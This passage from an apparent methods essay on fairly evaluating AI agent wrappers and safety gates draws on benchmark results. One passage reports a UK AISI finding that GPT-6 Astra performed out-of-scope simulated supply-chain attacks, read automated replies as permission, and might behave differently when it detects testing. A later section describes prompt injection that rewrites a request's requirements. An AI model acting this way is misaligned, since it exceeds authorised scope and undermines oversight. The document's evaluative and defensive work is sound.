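On a single attempt, the plain agent, Codex, scored below both harnesses, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2. The gap to MAPTA is probably real, but chance could account for the gap to PentestGPT V2. Codex's results changed from one run to the next on 22 of the 104 tasks with GPT-5 and on 18 with GPT-5.2. If each published score comes from a single run with the same variability, MAPTA's lead of 10 tasks is about two and a half times its standard error, and PentestGPT V2's lead of about 5 is about one and a half times.

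With two attempts, plain Codex did slightly better than both harnesses, but its two full runs with GPT-5 cost $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's single run. MAPTA also cost less per task than one plain run, $0.21 against $0.27. Its design therefore seems to lower the cost as well as solve more tasks on the first try.

The two-attempt score suits tasks where a failed attempt does no harm and success is easy to recognise. It would be the wrong measure for the hospital, because a clean report on the second attempt does not undo a leak of patients' names on the first. The hospital needs the agent to get it right every time. Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 tasks in at least one of two runs but only 59 in both.

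Those repeat runs also show that chance alone can produce a recovery rate. Codex's second run with GPT-5 solved 11 of the 34 tasks that the first run failed, and failed 11 of the 70 that the first run solved. If the second run were mistaken for a wrapped arm, it would appear to have a recovery rate of 32% and a damage rate of 16%, with a net effect of zero. That recovery rate is higher than the 19.9% that Naik and colleagues report for their guard. This objection does not apply to their result, because chance should produce about as many lost successes as recoveries, and they found 2 lost successes and 30 recoveries. Readers can make this check only if a report gives lost successes as well as recoveries.

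Newer models improved the plain agent's results more than either harness did. Codex averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The last figure is slightly above PentestGPT V2's best published score of 91%, obtained with Claude Opus 4.5. The spending limit per task rose with each model, from $0.75 to $1.50 to $5, but this explains only part of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each.

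The gap can shrink even if the harnesses work as well as before, because a stronger raw model leaves fewer failures to fix. MAPTA's 9.6-point gain is 29% of plain Codex's failure rate with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2's 5.2-point gain is 26% of the lower failure rate with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.5, plain Codex fails on only 7.7% of tasks. A harness that removed about a quarter of those failures would add about two points, too few to detect reliably on 104 tasks. This estimate extrapolates from two different harnesses, and nobody in the study ran either of them with GPT-5.5.

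Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the harnesses, so both gaps come from comparisons with historical controls. About 40 of the applications needed repairs before they would run, so the plain agents and the harnesses did not face identical tasks. Their settings for reasoning effort and budget also differed. The benchmark is public, and a newer model may have seen discussions of it in training. The study gives good evidence that a plain agent achieves most of what the harnesses do, but the exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

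### One clinical wrapper on four models

A wrapper's gain in percentage points depends on both how often the raw model fails and how well the wrapper deals with those failures. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) applied one wrapper to four models on the same cases, which makes it possible to separate the two.

The wrapper consists only of instructions. Before answering a medical question, the model must list the evidence it has and what is missing, judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it is not. The raw arm used a short prompt asking for an answer as accurate and safe as possible. Each model answered 300 cases in both arms. The cases came from doctors' questions, health conversations and diagnostic records, and many had clinically important details removed.

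The main outcome was unsafe overconfidence, which means giving a definite diagnosis or treatment plan on insufficient or contradictory information without admitting uncertainty or asking for what is missing. A language model scored the answers, and the size of the effect depends on which model is used as the scorer. A separate test counted how many complete cases with a known diagnosis the models got right.

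| Model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, with wrapper | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 | 74% | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 | 37% | −58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 | 42% | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 | 53% | −10 |

The absolute reduction for Opus is almost seven times that for Grok, but the relative reduction is only 1.4 times as large. Most of the difference in absolute reduction comes from headroom, since Grok gave few unsafe answers to begin with. The wrapper removed about half of them. Gemini had the most headroom of the four models and the second-largest absolute reduction, but the smallest relative one.

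Someone deciding whether to use the wrapper needs the absolute figure, which works out to one fewer unsafe answer for about every 2 questions put to Opus and about every 16 put to Grok. The relative figure is better for comparing how well the wrapper works on different models, but it can make a small benefit sound large if it is quoted without the raw failure rate.

Across all four models, 348 answers changed from unsafe to safe and 52 from safe to unsafe. The raw models gave 592 unsafe answers and 608 safe ones, so the recovery rate was 59% and the damage rate 8.6%, with a break-even failure rate of 12.7%. Grok's unsafe answers fell from 36 to 17, even though its raw failure rate of 12.0% was below break-even and the pooled rates would predict a slightly worse result with the wrapper. Since only 17 of its wrapped answers were unsafe, the wrapper damaged at most 17 of its 264 safe answers,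 or 6.4%, which is less than the pooled damage rate. Calculating a break-even rate for a particular model therefore requires measuring both rates on that model.

A raw model may also make many errors that the wrapper can't fix. On diagnostic cases with full information, the judge marked 64.0% of the raw answers as unsafe, compared with 54.5% on cases with missing test results. The wrapper lowered the unsafe rate by 27.8 points on the cases with missing tests but by only 6.7 points on the full-information cases, a change that could be due to chance. The wrapper asks the model to look for missing evidence, which can't help much when no evidence is missing.

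The last column of the table shows damage that the main outcome does not count. The main outcome scores refusing to diagnose a complete case as safe, although a refusal is useless to the doctor. With the wrapper, Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%. Its safety gain of 30 points was the second largest of the four, though Afrasyab describes it as small. The drop in correct diagnoses is a better objection to using the wrapper with Gemini than the size of the safety gain.

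Whether the lost diagnoses outweigh the safety gain depends on how many of a clinic's cases are complete. If one lost diagnosis counts the same as one unsafe answer, and the table's safety gain is taken as the effect on incomplete cases, the wrapper does more good than harm unless complete cases exceed about 86% of the workload for Opus, 39% for Grok and 34% for Gemini. These limits are rough, since some of the 300 cases were complete and no clinician has checked the scoring of the diagnoses. Even so, Grok, with its low raw failure rate, may gain little from this wrapper in a clinic where most records are complete.

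### Do stronger models need wrappers less?

Some of this evidence fits well with the idea that stronger models need wrappers less. A better model closed most of the gap between Codex and the specialised harnesses, and safety instructions did almost nothing for the strongest models in Naik and colleagues' study. In a governance study on the CHI-Bench benchmark, the added layer had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. In such cases, the wrapper probably adds an ability the stronger model already has, such as planning a task or noticing an obvious risk.

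The clinical results fit the idea less well. Opus 4.8 is highly capable, but it gave unsafe answers almost five times as often as Grok under the standard prompt. Knowing more medicine does not by itself make a model hold back when information is missing.

A more capable model can be the less safe baseline. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the full study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI gave the models a simulated security exercise and recorded whether they acted against targets outside its scope, all of them simulated. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra took the most serious kind of out-of-scope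 action in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI tested the older GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios and recorded no such action.

Astra is clearly the more capable of the two newer models at this kind of work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a different and harder AISI test in which Astra reached the assigned goal in every completed run and Sol never did. Greater skill may also explain part of the difference in out-of-scope actions, because a model needs skill to reach the most serious stage. Whether a gate helps, though, depends more on how often the model fails than on why. The hospital's invented gate, with its break-even rate of 20%, would gain 4.6 points on Astra, which fails in 29.2% of cases, and lose almost 7 on Sol, which fails in 6.3%.

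OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, and OpenAI describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be true because AISI modelled its scenarios on an earlier incident in which AI agents had gone out of bounds, while OpenAI used a broad range of internal work. Astra may behave better than Sol on most tasks and worse in the situations AISI chose. Both organisations also warn that a model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. A raw failure rate therefore depends on the test cases as well as the model, and a hospital should measure it on the kind of work it will give the agent, including the rare situations it most fears.

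AISI's figure also doesn't measure the failure rate of the product customers use, because the tests used a pre-release version of Astra with the classifiers that block cyber attacks switched off. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to stop this behaviour, so a company testing its own gate should leave those safeguards on in both arms.

The automatic replies to the model's questions may also have affected the rate. Astra often asked for permission before acting, and the reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In a workplace where a person reads and refuses such requests, Astra's raw failure rate might be much lower, while Sol's would stay the same. A gate that passes risky actions to a person would then help Astra less than AISI's figures suggest,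 because Astra already asks about many of those actions.

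## Which simpler alternatives should the wrapper have to beat?

If a wrapped model beats the raw model under fair conditions, something in the wrapper helped, but the comparison can't show what. A wrapper usually adds several things at once, such as longer instructions, extra model calls, a second attempt after a failure, and the checking logic its developers care about. The raw model has none of these. Suppose the hospital's gate raises the number of correct reports from 70 to 75 in 100. If adding one line to the agent's prompt, telling it to look for patients' names in the appendix, also produces 75, the hospital did not need a gate for that gain.

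An arm with that line is an active control, a simpler remedy for the same fault. Another kind of active control leaves the prompt alone and uses the wrapper's extra computation for a simple method, such as taking a vote over several attempts or having the model review its own draft. The experiment still needs the raw arm, because a control can itself do harm, as the access rules did in the prompt of Xiang and colleagues' database agent.

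### One sentence against a long procedure

CHI-Bench is a benchmark of 75 tasks in healthcare administration. In prior authorization, the agent prepares a clinic's request for an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilization management, it works for the insurer and reviews such requests. In care management, it deals with patients, played by another language model. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every required check. A partial score between 0 and 1 gives credit for meeting some of them.

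Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, placed a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters in front of each task. It sets out a working cycle and lists nine kinds of decision that the agent must not take alone. They had also noticed a common fault in the weaker, openly available models: an agent would enter something into a system, never check that the system had saved it, and move on. So they tested a raw agent with one added sentence, which asked it to re-read every write to confirm that it had persisted. A further arm used the procedure condensed to about 1,200 characters. These are the results for Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, on 20 tasks from the first two areas:

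| Arm | Average partial score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 0.431 | 2 of 20 |
| Full procedure | 0.393 | 1 of 20 |
| Condensed procedure | 0.478 | 2 of 20 |
| One sentence | 0.590 | 4 of 20 |

The sentence outperformed a text at least fifty times as long. A developer who had only the raw arm for comparison might have concluded that instructions don't help this model, or might have written a longer procedure.

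The net gain is only two tasks, though, so an exact paired test can't give a p-value below 0.5, and Johnson and Naimi's own sign test gives about 0.75. The result doesn't establish that the sentence works, but there is also no evidence in favour of the long procedure on this model.

Johnson and Naimi blame the procedure's length, arguing that a model with little spare capacity must keep track of the instructions while doing the task. The condensed version did better, which fits this explanation, but condensing the procedure also changes what the model is told to do. Padding the single sentence with neutral text to the procedure's length would be a cleaner test. The single sentence also adds tool calls, because the agent has to re-read every write, so some of its apparent benefit may come from the extra work.

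Johnson and Naimi compared the procedure with a higher reasoning-effort setting on another open model, gpt-oss-120B. In prior authorization, the higher setting raised the partial score by about 0.05 with no new instructions, about as much as the procedure did. Using both raised it by 0.099. In care management, the combination scored below the raw model, and the number of tasks the agent finished fell from three or four of 25 to none.

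Stronger models gave mixed results.

| Model and area | Passed, raw | Passed, with procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, prior authorization | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, utilization management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prior authorization | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, utilization management | 5 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, care management | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

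In prior authorization, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each went from three passes to eight without losing any of the original three, which is the best evidence that the procedure can help. But Gemini's partial score in utilization management fell by 0.248. Opus had no one-sentence arm, so its 16-point gain shows that something in those 5,200 characters was useful, but not that Opus needed all of them.

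A short edit to the procedure also fixed a fault in how the agent used a tool. In some cases the tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have held back, and one frontier model always followed the recommendation. The procedure's instruction to drive each case to completion made this worse. Permitting the agent to overrule the tool had changed nothing. When Johnson and Naimi rewrote the paragraph containing that instruction so that denying, holding and escalating a request counted as equally complete outcomes, the task that had been hardest to fix went from a score of 0 to a full pass.

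### Instructions alone, and verdicts without reasoning

Companies often want an assistant that sticks to one job, and a gate that blocks off-topic requests is an obvious way to get one. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler alternative, which is to rely on instructions alone. It turned each of 20 open models into 21 single-purpose agents, such as one that only books medical appointments. The system prompts were detailed, with lists of allowed and forbidden topics and examples of refusals. On average, the agents still failed to refuse 12% of plainly off-topic questions and 71% of those disguised as part of the job, such as a school fractions problem presented as an item in a compliance audit.

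Lei and colleagues then added short prompts that directed the model back to its policy or to the core of the user's question. They report gains of up to 41% (for Llama-3.3 70B) from the policy prompt and up to 23% from the question prompt. Steering the models' internal activations helped little. A vendor selling a topic gate should therefore compare it with both a policy reminder and the original system prompt. The vendor should also measure how often each version accepts legitimate questions, since a reminder to refuse can make the model refuse those too.

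A prompt may be a harder control to beat on one model than on another. Naik and colleagues' safety instructions, for example, helped DeepSeek-V3.2 but hardly helped stronger models. An evaluator therefore has to run the control on the model that will be used.

Active controls can also test a compute-heavy part of a gate. Many recent guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, on the assumption that this makes the verdict more accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained two versions of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same 127,465 examples. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Averaged over three training runs, the reasoning guard had an F1 of 81.35 and the verdict-only guard 81.42.

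That is a good active control because only the reasoning differs between the arms. When Na had a reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was mostly settled before the reasoning was written. Na also built LeanGuard, a smaller verdict-only classifier, which scored 82.90 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. This shows that a guard that uses little compute can be good enough. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, since LeanGuard also differs in architecture and pretraining.

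The same caution applies to the study's most striking figures. With thresholds set so that each guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The two guards have different architectures, so the gap may not be due to the reasoning. The tests also consist of short labelled texts, and Na expects reasoning to be more useful where a policy takes several steps to apply or the guard must look something up. A gate on the hospital's agent could be such a case, because the gate may need to check whether somebody approved a release last week.

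### Giving both arms the same budget

A wrapper that checks, rejects and retries uses more computation than the raw model, and extra computation often improves results however a developer uses it. Giving the raw model the same amount of computation removes this advantage. The invented figures below show how the hospital could do this.

1. Count everything the wrapped arm uses per report, including the gate's own calls, its feedback and any retries. Suppose the raw agent uses 20,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and the gated agent uses 50,000.
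2. Give the raw model the same total to spend in a plain way. It could write two complete drafts in a sandbox for 40,000 tokens and spend the remaining 10,000 choosing between them.
3. Match the feedback. If the gate can run a search for record numbers, the raw model should see the results of the same search when it chooses.
4. Score one published report per case in each arm. Counting a success whenever either draft was right would assume that somebody always knows which draft to pick.

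Extra attempts help less when the model repeats its mistakes. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 70%, two attempts would give 91% and five would give 99.8%. In practice, the chance is lower because the model fails some tasks every time.

Two older studies support using such controls. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own answers without outside feedback often made them worse, and that a debate between copies of a model did no better than a vote over the same number of answers. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues showed that retrying failed programs could match much more complex coding agents at a lower cost. Both studies tested models that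 are now long out of date.

Newer models give a similar picture. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Their subject was harness evolution, in which a model studies an agent's failures and rewrites the prompts, tools and memory around it, then tries again. Earlier work had compared evolved harnesses with the starting harness, but not with plain repetition at the same cost. Wang and colleagues gave every method five attempts per task and started them all from the same minimal harness. These are the averages over the three models:

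| Method | Solved, no test results available (%) | Solved in at least one attempt, with test results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Each attempt revises the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

The middle column is closer to ordinary use, where nobody supplies the right answer. Having the model choose the best of five independent attempts worked slightly better there than any method that rewrote the harness. Self-revision gained 1.1 points on average, improving two models but lowering GPT-5.4's score by 2.3 points. That result is milder than the one Huang and colleagues reported, but it is still a small gain for five attempts. Revision became the strongest method when the model could see test results, so reliable outside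 feedback seems to matter more than how the model uses it.

Wang and colleagues also compare 82.0% for independent attempts with 69.7% for the evolved harness when the tests are available. That comparison favors repetition, because the 82.0% comes from the best of five attempts, selected using the tests, while the 69.7% comes from one attempt with the finished harness. In the table's last column, which is a fairer comparison, the evolved harness is three points behind, or fewer than three tasks in 89. The study therefore gives no sign that evolution adds anything to repetition on these tasks, but it doesn't show that evolution does much harm.

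A wrapper could show its value by solving many of the tasks that Opus fails even after repeated attempts. Opus solved 69.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 84.8% in at least one of five independent attempts. If every task had the same 69.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 99.8% of them. Instead, Opus failed about 15% of the tasks all five times.

Wang and colleagues compared a fixed harness with one that the model could extend during play by writing its own notes and tools. They tested both on ARC-AGI-3, where the player must work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle by trying things, and allowed 2,000 moves per game. The extendable harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one game, Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen with the fixed harness and cleared only one of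 six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could write a tool to compare the symbols, it cleared all six in 256 moves.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the budget counts only moves in the game, not the additional computation used to write and use tools. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Terra's score is 1.8 times that of the strong fixed harness but more than eight times the 4.6 it scored in plain Codex.

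Competing wrappers also need equal budgets. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models that evolved harnesses scored higher when given 48 hours instead of 24, so a wrapper that gets more time has an advantage unrelated to its design. When Wang and colleagues doubled Opus's attempts from five to ten, with test results available, rewriting the harness for each task overtook plain revision, by 94.4% to 93.1%. They attributed the difference to ordinary variation between runs.

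### When one arm gets more tuning

Developers may work for weeks to improve a wrapper's instructions but leave the raw model with the first prompt anyone wrote. Spending the same amount on both during the test does not correct for this. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) encountered this problem in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* when studying systems that have a language model write a program, score it and produce new versions over hundreds of rounds.

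One study compared the program-search system ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. The first method asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. The second also shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran, without favouring the good ones. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same family. The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so a few of these results could change if the comparison were repeated.

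The comparison was fair only because Gideoni and colleagues gave every method the same prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints, such as where to try the larger circles. The system reached its published result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure the effect precisely, but if only ShinkaEvolve had received the hints, readers would have credited their effect to its search method. Similarly, if the prompt for the hospital's gate lists the formats of the hospital's record numbers, the raw agent should get that list too.

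Improving the setup raised performance more than switching methods did. On one of the nine problems, all the methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all of them reached 0.3482.

Tuning and testing a wrapper on the same cases gives it another advantage, even if the developer only chooses between candidates. Gideoni and colleagues used questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to examine three methods that design scaffolds automatically. Each method tried dozens of scaffolds and kept the one with the best score. On the next year's questions, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10%, while the accuracy of a simple majority vote over repeated answers fell by about 5%. Every chosen scaffold then scored below the majority vote.

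Chance alone would produce much of that fall. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 passes through the 30 questions to reduce the standard deviation of a score to half a point, so the usual three passes leave it at about 2.2 points. If a developer scores 50 equally good scaffolds with that much noise, the top scorer will look about five points better than it is. The same would happen if a developer tried 50 thresholds for a gate and reported the best score. The researchers recommend retesting the leading candidates with more repetitions and reporting final results on the equivalent of at least 300 questions.

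Wang and colleagues tested this directly by evolving a harness on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, choosing the best version on another 10, and testing it on the remaining 34. The average gain was zero, compared with about two points when they evolved and tested it on the same tasks. They suspect that the evolved harness relied on shortcuts specific to its training tasks. But the edits they describe for this method are mostly general, such as advice to recheck a task's constraints before finishing, and they also found some hard tasks that the edits did not affect. With 34 test tasks, the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but its result doesn't support a large one.

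Both problems affect the highest score in the CHI-Bench study. After testing the general procedure, Johnson and Naimi added general rules for making decisions and then a checklist for each case, describing what finished work should contain. They wrote the checklists from the case's own policy and published standards, without looking at the answer key. The scores for Opus 4.8 in prior authorization built up like this:

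| Arm | Passed (25 tasks) |
|---|---|
| Raw model | 24% |
| General procedure | 40% |
| Procedure and decision rules | 48% |
| Procedure, decision rules and case checklist | 68% |
| The same, with the best of five attempts selected | 84% |

The last 16 points, from 68% to 84%, come from extra attempts. Johnson and Naimi report the two scores separately and warn readers not to treat them as one scale. The method for selecting among the attempts did not use the answer key, so a hospital could copy it. However, a fair comparison with 84% would give raw Opus five attempts and the same selection method. Without that test, 68% against 24% is the better comparison.

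Even the 68% is probably too high for new cases, because Johnson and Naimi improved the checklists after seeing which of these 25 tasks had failed. For example, they learned that the benchmark gives credit for the billing codes written in the patient's chart, not the codes a textbook would recommend. The 68% comes from a single later run with the checklists frozen. They call this run held-out, but it used the same 25 tasks, so it guards against choosing a lucky run but not against fitting the checklists to those tasks. An informative active control would be raw Opus with one added sentence telling it to copy the codes from the chart.

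Removing the case checklists lowered the score to 48%. The checklists had gained seven tasks and lost two, which could be due to chance. Johnson and Naimi conclude that most of the improvement comes from general governance, since the 95% interval around 48% starts at 30%, above the raw model's 24%. But the two intervals overlap, because the raw model's runs up to 43%. Johnson and Naimi describe all their results as exploratory, with at most 25 tasks per area and usually one run of each. When they re-ran five borderline tasks, two changed outcome. They regard new tasks as the stronger test.

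A fair comparison would give the wrapper and the control the same number of rounds of improvement on development cases, then freeze both and test them on cases that neither developer has seen. More tuning will not always strengthen the control. For example, Dhakal and colleagues' plain coding agent did no better when given security instructions.

### When an unmatched comparison is enough

A hospital deciding whether to install a gate may only want to know whether its agent does better with the gate than without it. If the hospital can afford the extra computation and would not otherwise have spent the money on five drafts, the raw arm is the right comparison and the budgets need not match. The gain Naik and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.5 is valid evidence that the guarded system did better on their tasks, even though the raw agent had no retries. It is much weaker evidence that the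 guard's three checks caused the gain.

The buyer still has some interest in why the gate helps. If the gate more than doubles the cost of each report, and writing two drafts and choosing between them would give the same result, the hospital could do without the gate's software and maintenance. A developer also needs to know which part to improve.

Some matched controls can't be used in practice. The hospital can compare two drafts before it publishes either, but an agent that telephones patients or moves money can't make five attempts and keep the best. In these cases, the control should have the same chances to act as the gated agent, and it can use its extra computation only to think or check before acting.

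Matching one resource also leaves others unequal. With the same $20 budget, Gideoni and colleagues' plain methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. In Dhakal and colleagues' study, the specialised harness MAPTA cost less per task than the plain agent, so matching on price would have favoured the harness. A report should state the number of calls, cost and time for every arm, and the experiment should match the arms on whichever of these limits the intended use.

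The comparison needed depends on the claim. Testing whether reports are safer with the gate installed only requires a comparison with the model running without the gate. If the claim is that the gate makes reports safer by recognising risky actions, the test also needs an arm with the same calls, retries and interruptions but no ability to recognise risk.

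## Does the gain come from the gate's judgement or from blocking more?

The simplest arm with no ability to recognise risk is a random gate, which blocks a fixed share of actions without examining them. It still reduces unsafe actions, because some of the actions it blocks are unsafe. A real gate shows judgement only if it does better than a random gate that blocks the same share of actions.

### What a random gate achieves

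Suppose that without a gate an agent would take U unsafe actions and G useful ones. A random gate blocks each of them with probability b. On average it leaves U(1 − b) unsafe actions and G(1 − b) useful ones, so both fall by the same share. The proportion of executed actions that are unsafe stays the same:

U(1 − b) / [U(1 − b) + G(1 − b)] = U / (U + G).

A gate with judgement blocks a share t of the unsafe actions and a smaller share f of the useful ones. The difference t − f measures how well the gate tells the two apart. The difference is zero for a random gate, because t and f both equal the share b of all actions that it blocks, and it is also zero for a gate that blocks everything or nothing.

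Take 100 of the hospital's reports, and suppose that 30 would leak names and 70 are clean. The random gate and the selective gate in this invented table each block 31 reports:

| Gate | Leaks left | Clean reports published |
|---|---|---|
| Never blocks | 30 | 70 |
| Random, b = 31% | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| Selective, t = 80%, f = 10% | 6 | 63 |
| Always blocks | 0 | 0 |

If we counted only leaks, the random gate would show a 31% improvement and the always-block gate would rank first. Counting the blocked clean reports as well shows that neither gate distinguishes leaks from clean reports. These counts don't determine how many delayed reports are worth accepting to prevent one leak.

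The formula covers a single decision per case, but agents act many times in a run. If a gate blocks 5% of actions at random and a block ends the run, only 36% of 20-step runs reach the end (0.95^20), so a leak at the last step would become 64% less common. If the agent may instead propose a blocked action twice more, the random gate stops that action for good only when it blocks three times in a row, about once in 8,000 actions. Any safety gain from such a gate would then come almost entirely from the agent dropping or changing the action after a block.

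### Random gates matched to a real one

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Signed but Not Safe* what random gates would have left unblocked in a multi-agent system. One agent reads a request, such as a grant of computer access or a payment schedule, and lists each mandatory requirement as a quotation plus a rule that software can check. The software signs the list so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Other agents then work out a decision, and the software blocks any decision that breaks a listed rule.

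An attacker can defeat this by adding a line to the original request that withdraws or rewrites a requirement. The first agent then draws up a wrong list, which the signature protects. The gate under test examines the list before signing. Its most important check looks for sentences in the request that impose an obligation but have no valid entry in the list. If any check fails, the gate refuses the whole request.

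Each random gate in the comparison refuses at the same rate as the real gate refused ordinary requests when there was no attack. That rate was 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% for the three models. For Qwen3-8B, the calculation is 18 × (1 − 0.458) = 9.8.

| Model | Attacked requests | Unsafe decisions without the gate | Expected with a random gate | With the real gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 18 | 9.8 | 0 |
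| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 23 | 20.4 | 0 |
| gemma-4-12b | 36 | 35 | 27.2 | 0 |

The real gate looks far better than chance, but the comparison depends on which refusal rate the random gate copies. On the attacked requests, the real gate refused 37 of 48, 34 of 36 and all 36. Random gates with those higher rates would have left only about 4.1, 1.3 and 0 unsafe decisions. For gemma-4-12b, the real gate behaved identically to an always-block gate under attack. For gpt-oss-20b, a gate refusing 34 of 36 requests at random would catch all 23 unsafe decisions about 12% of the time.

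The results on attacked requests alone are therefore weak evidence of the gate's judgement on those two models. The stronger evidence is that the gate refused attacked requests more often than ordinary ones, by 31, 83 and 78 percentage points. Chen and colleagues anticipated the problem, and their analysis plan gave this difference the same weight as the fall in unsafe decisions.

The ordinary requests give a second test, since the models made some unsafe decisions without any attack. The counts reported for the gate's refusals allow a direct comparison with a random gate that refuses equally often:

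| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Unsafe decisions blocked (random gate) | Correct decisions blocked (random gate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 48 | 7 of 7 (3.2) | 4 of 21 (9.6) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 36 | 3 of 4 (0.4) | 1 of 23 (2.6) |
| gemma-4-12b | 8 of 36 | 6 of 6 (1.3) | 0 of 28 (6.2) |

The gate was selective, even with a refusal rate of 45.8%. On every model, it blocked more unsafe decisions and fewer correct ones than it would have by chance. The remaining refusals were for requests on which the system would have reached no decision anyway.

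With the gate, correct completions of ordinary requests still fell by 8.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b, but did not fall for gemma-4-12b. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the change as small only if its 90% interval lay within 5 points either way. Only gemma-4-12b met that condition. Although the average loss for gpt-oss-20b was small, its interval extended to a loss of 8.3 points.

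Like Guida and colleagues, Chen and colleagues applied their gate to recorded runs. Every attack arrived in text labelled as forwarded, and no ordinary request contained forwarded text, so a rule that refused anything forwarded would have separated the two groups perfectly. Chen and colleagues ruled out this explanation for the gate's success by showing that a version that ignored the labels made the same decision as the original on every request.

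The zeros in the first table are a best case, though, because the attacks used three fixed templates and the gate's list of suspicious phrases came partly from those templates. A reworded attack might get through. The arm without the gate also kept the signature and the later rule check, so the study measures what this gate adds to a system with other defences.

One of those other defences, the later rule check, passes the same test for Qwen3-8B. With no attack and no checks, agents that passed each other structured messages made 27 unsafe and 21 correct decisions in 48 tasks. With the signed list and the rule check, they made 7 unsafe and still 21 correct decisions, and the other 20 tasks ended with no decision. Stopping 20 tasks at random would have left about 16 unsafe and 12 correct decisions. On the other two models, the signed list slightly raised the number of unsafe decisions when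 there was no attack, from 1 to 4 and from 3 to 6 of 36, because the software enforced requirements that the first agent had copied out wrongly.

### Advice, a veto and six times the tokens

When a gate sends an action back for revision, you can't calculate the random gate's result, because that result depends on what the agent tries next. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested such a gate. Its predictor, usually another copy of the agent's model, forecasts a proposed action's outcome and whether the action will break a safety rule.

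The study compared three arms. In the first, the agent works without forecasts. In the advisory arm, it may ask for a forecast but doesn't have to follow it. In the veto arm, the predictor checks each eligible action before it runs. If the forecast risk is too high, the gate blocks the action, returns an explanation and checks whatever the agent proposes instead.

The digital tasks are office workflows with limits on tools, files and the flow of information. Safety adherence and task completion are scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit. The household tasks take place in a simulated home, and the table gives the percentage that passed the benchmark's checks for both completion and safety.

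| Model | Digital safety: none / advice / veto | Digital completion: none / advice / veto | Household safe success: none / advice / veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
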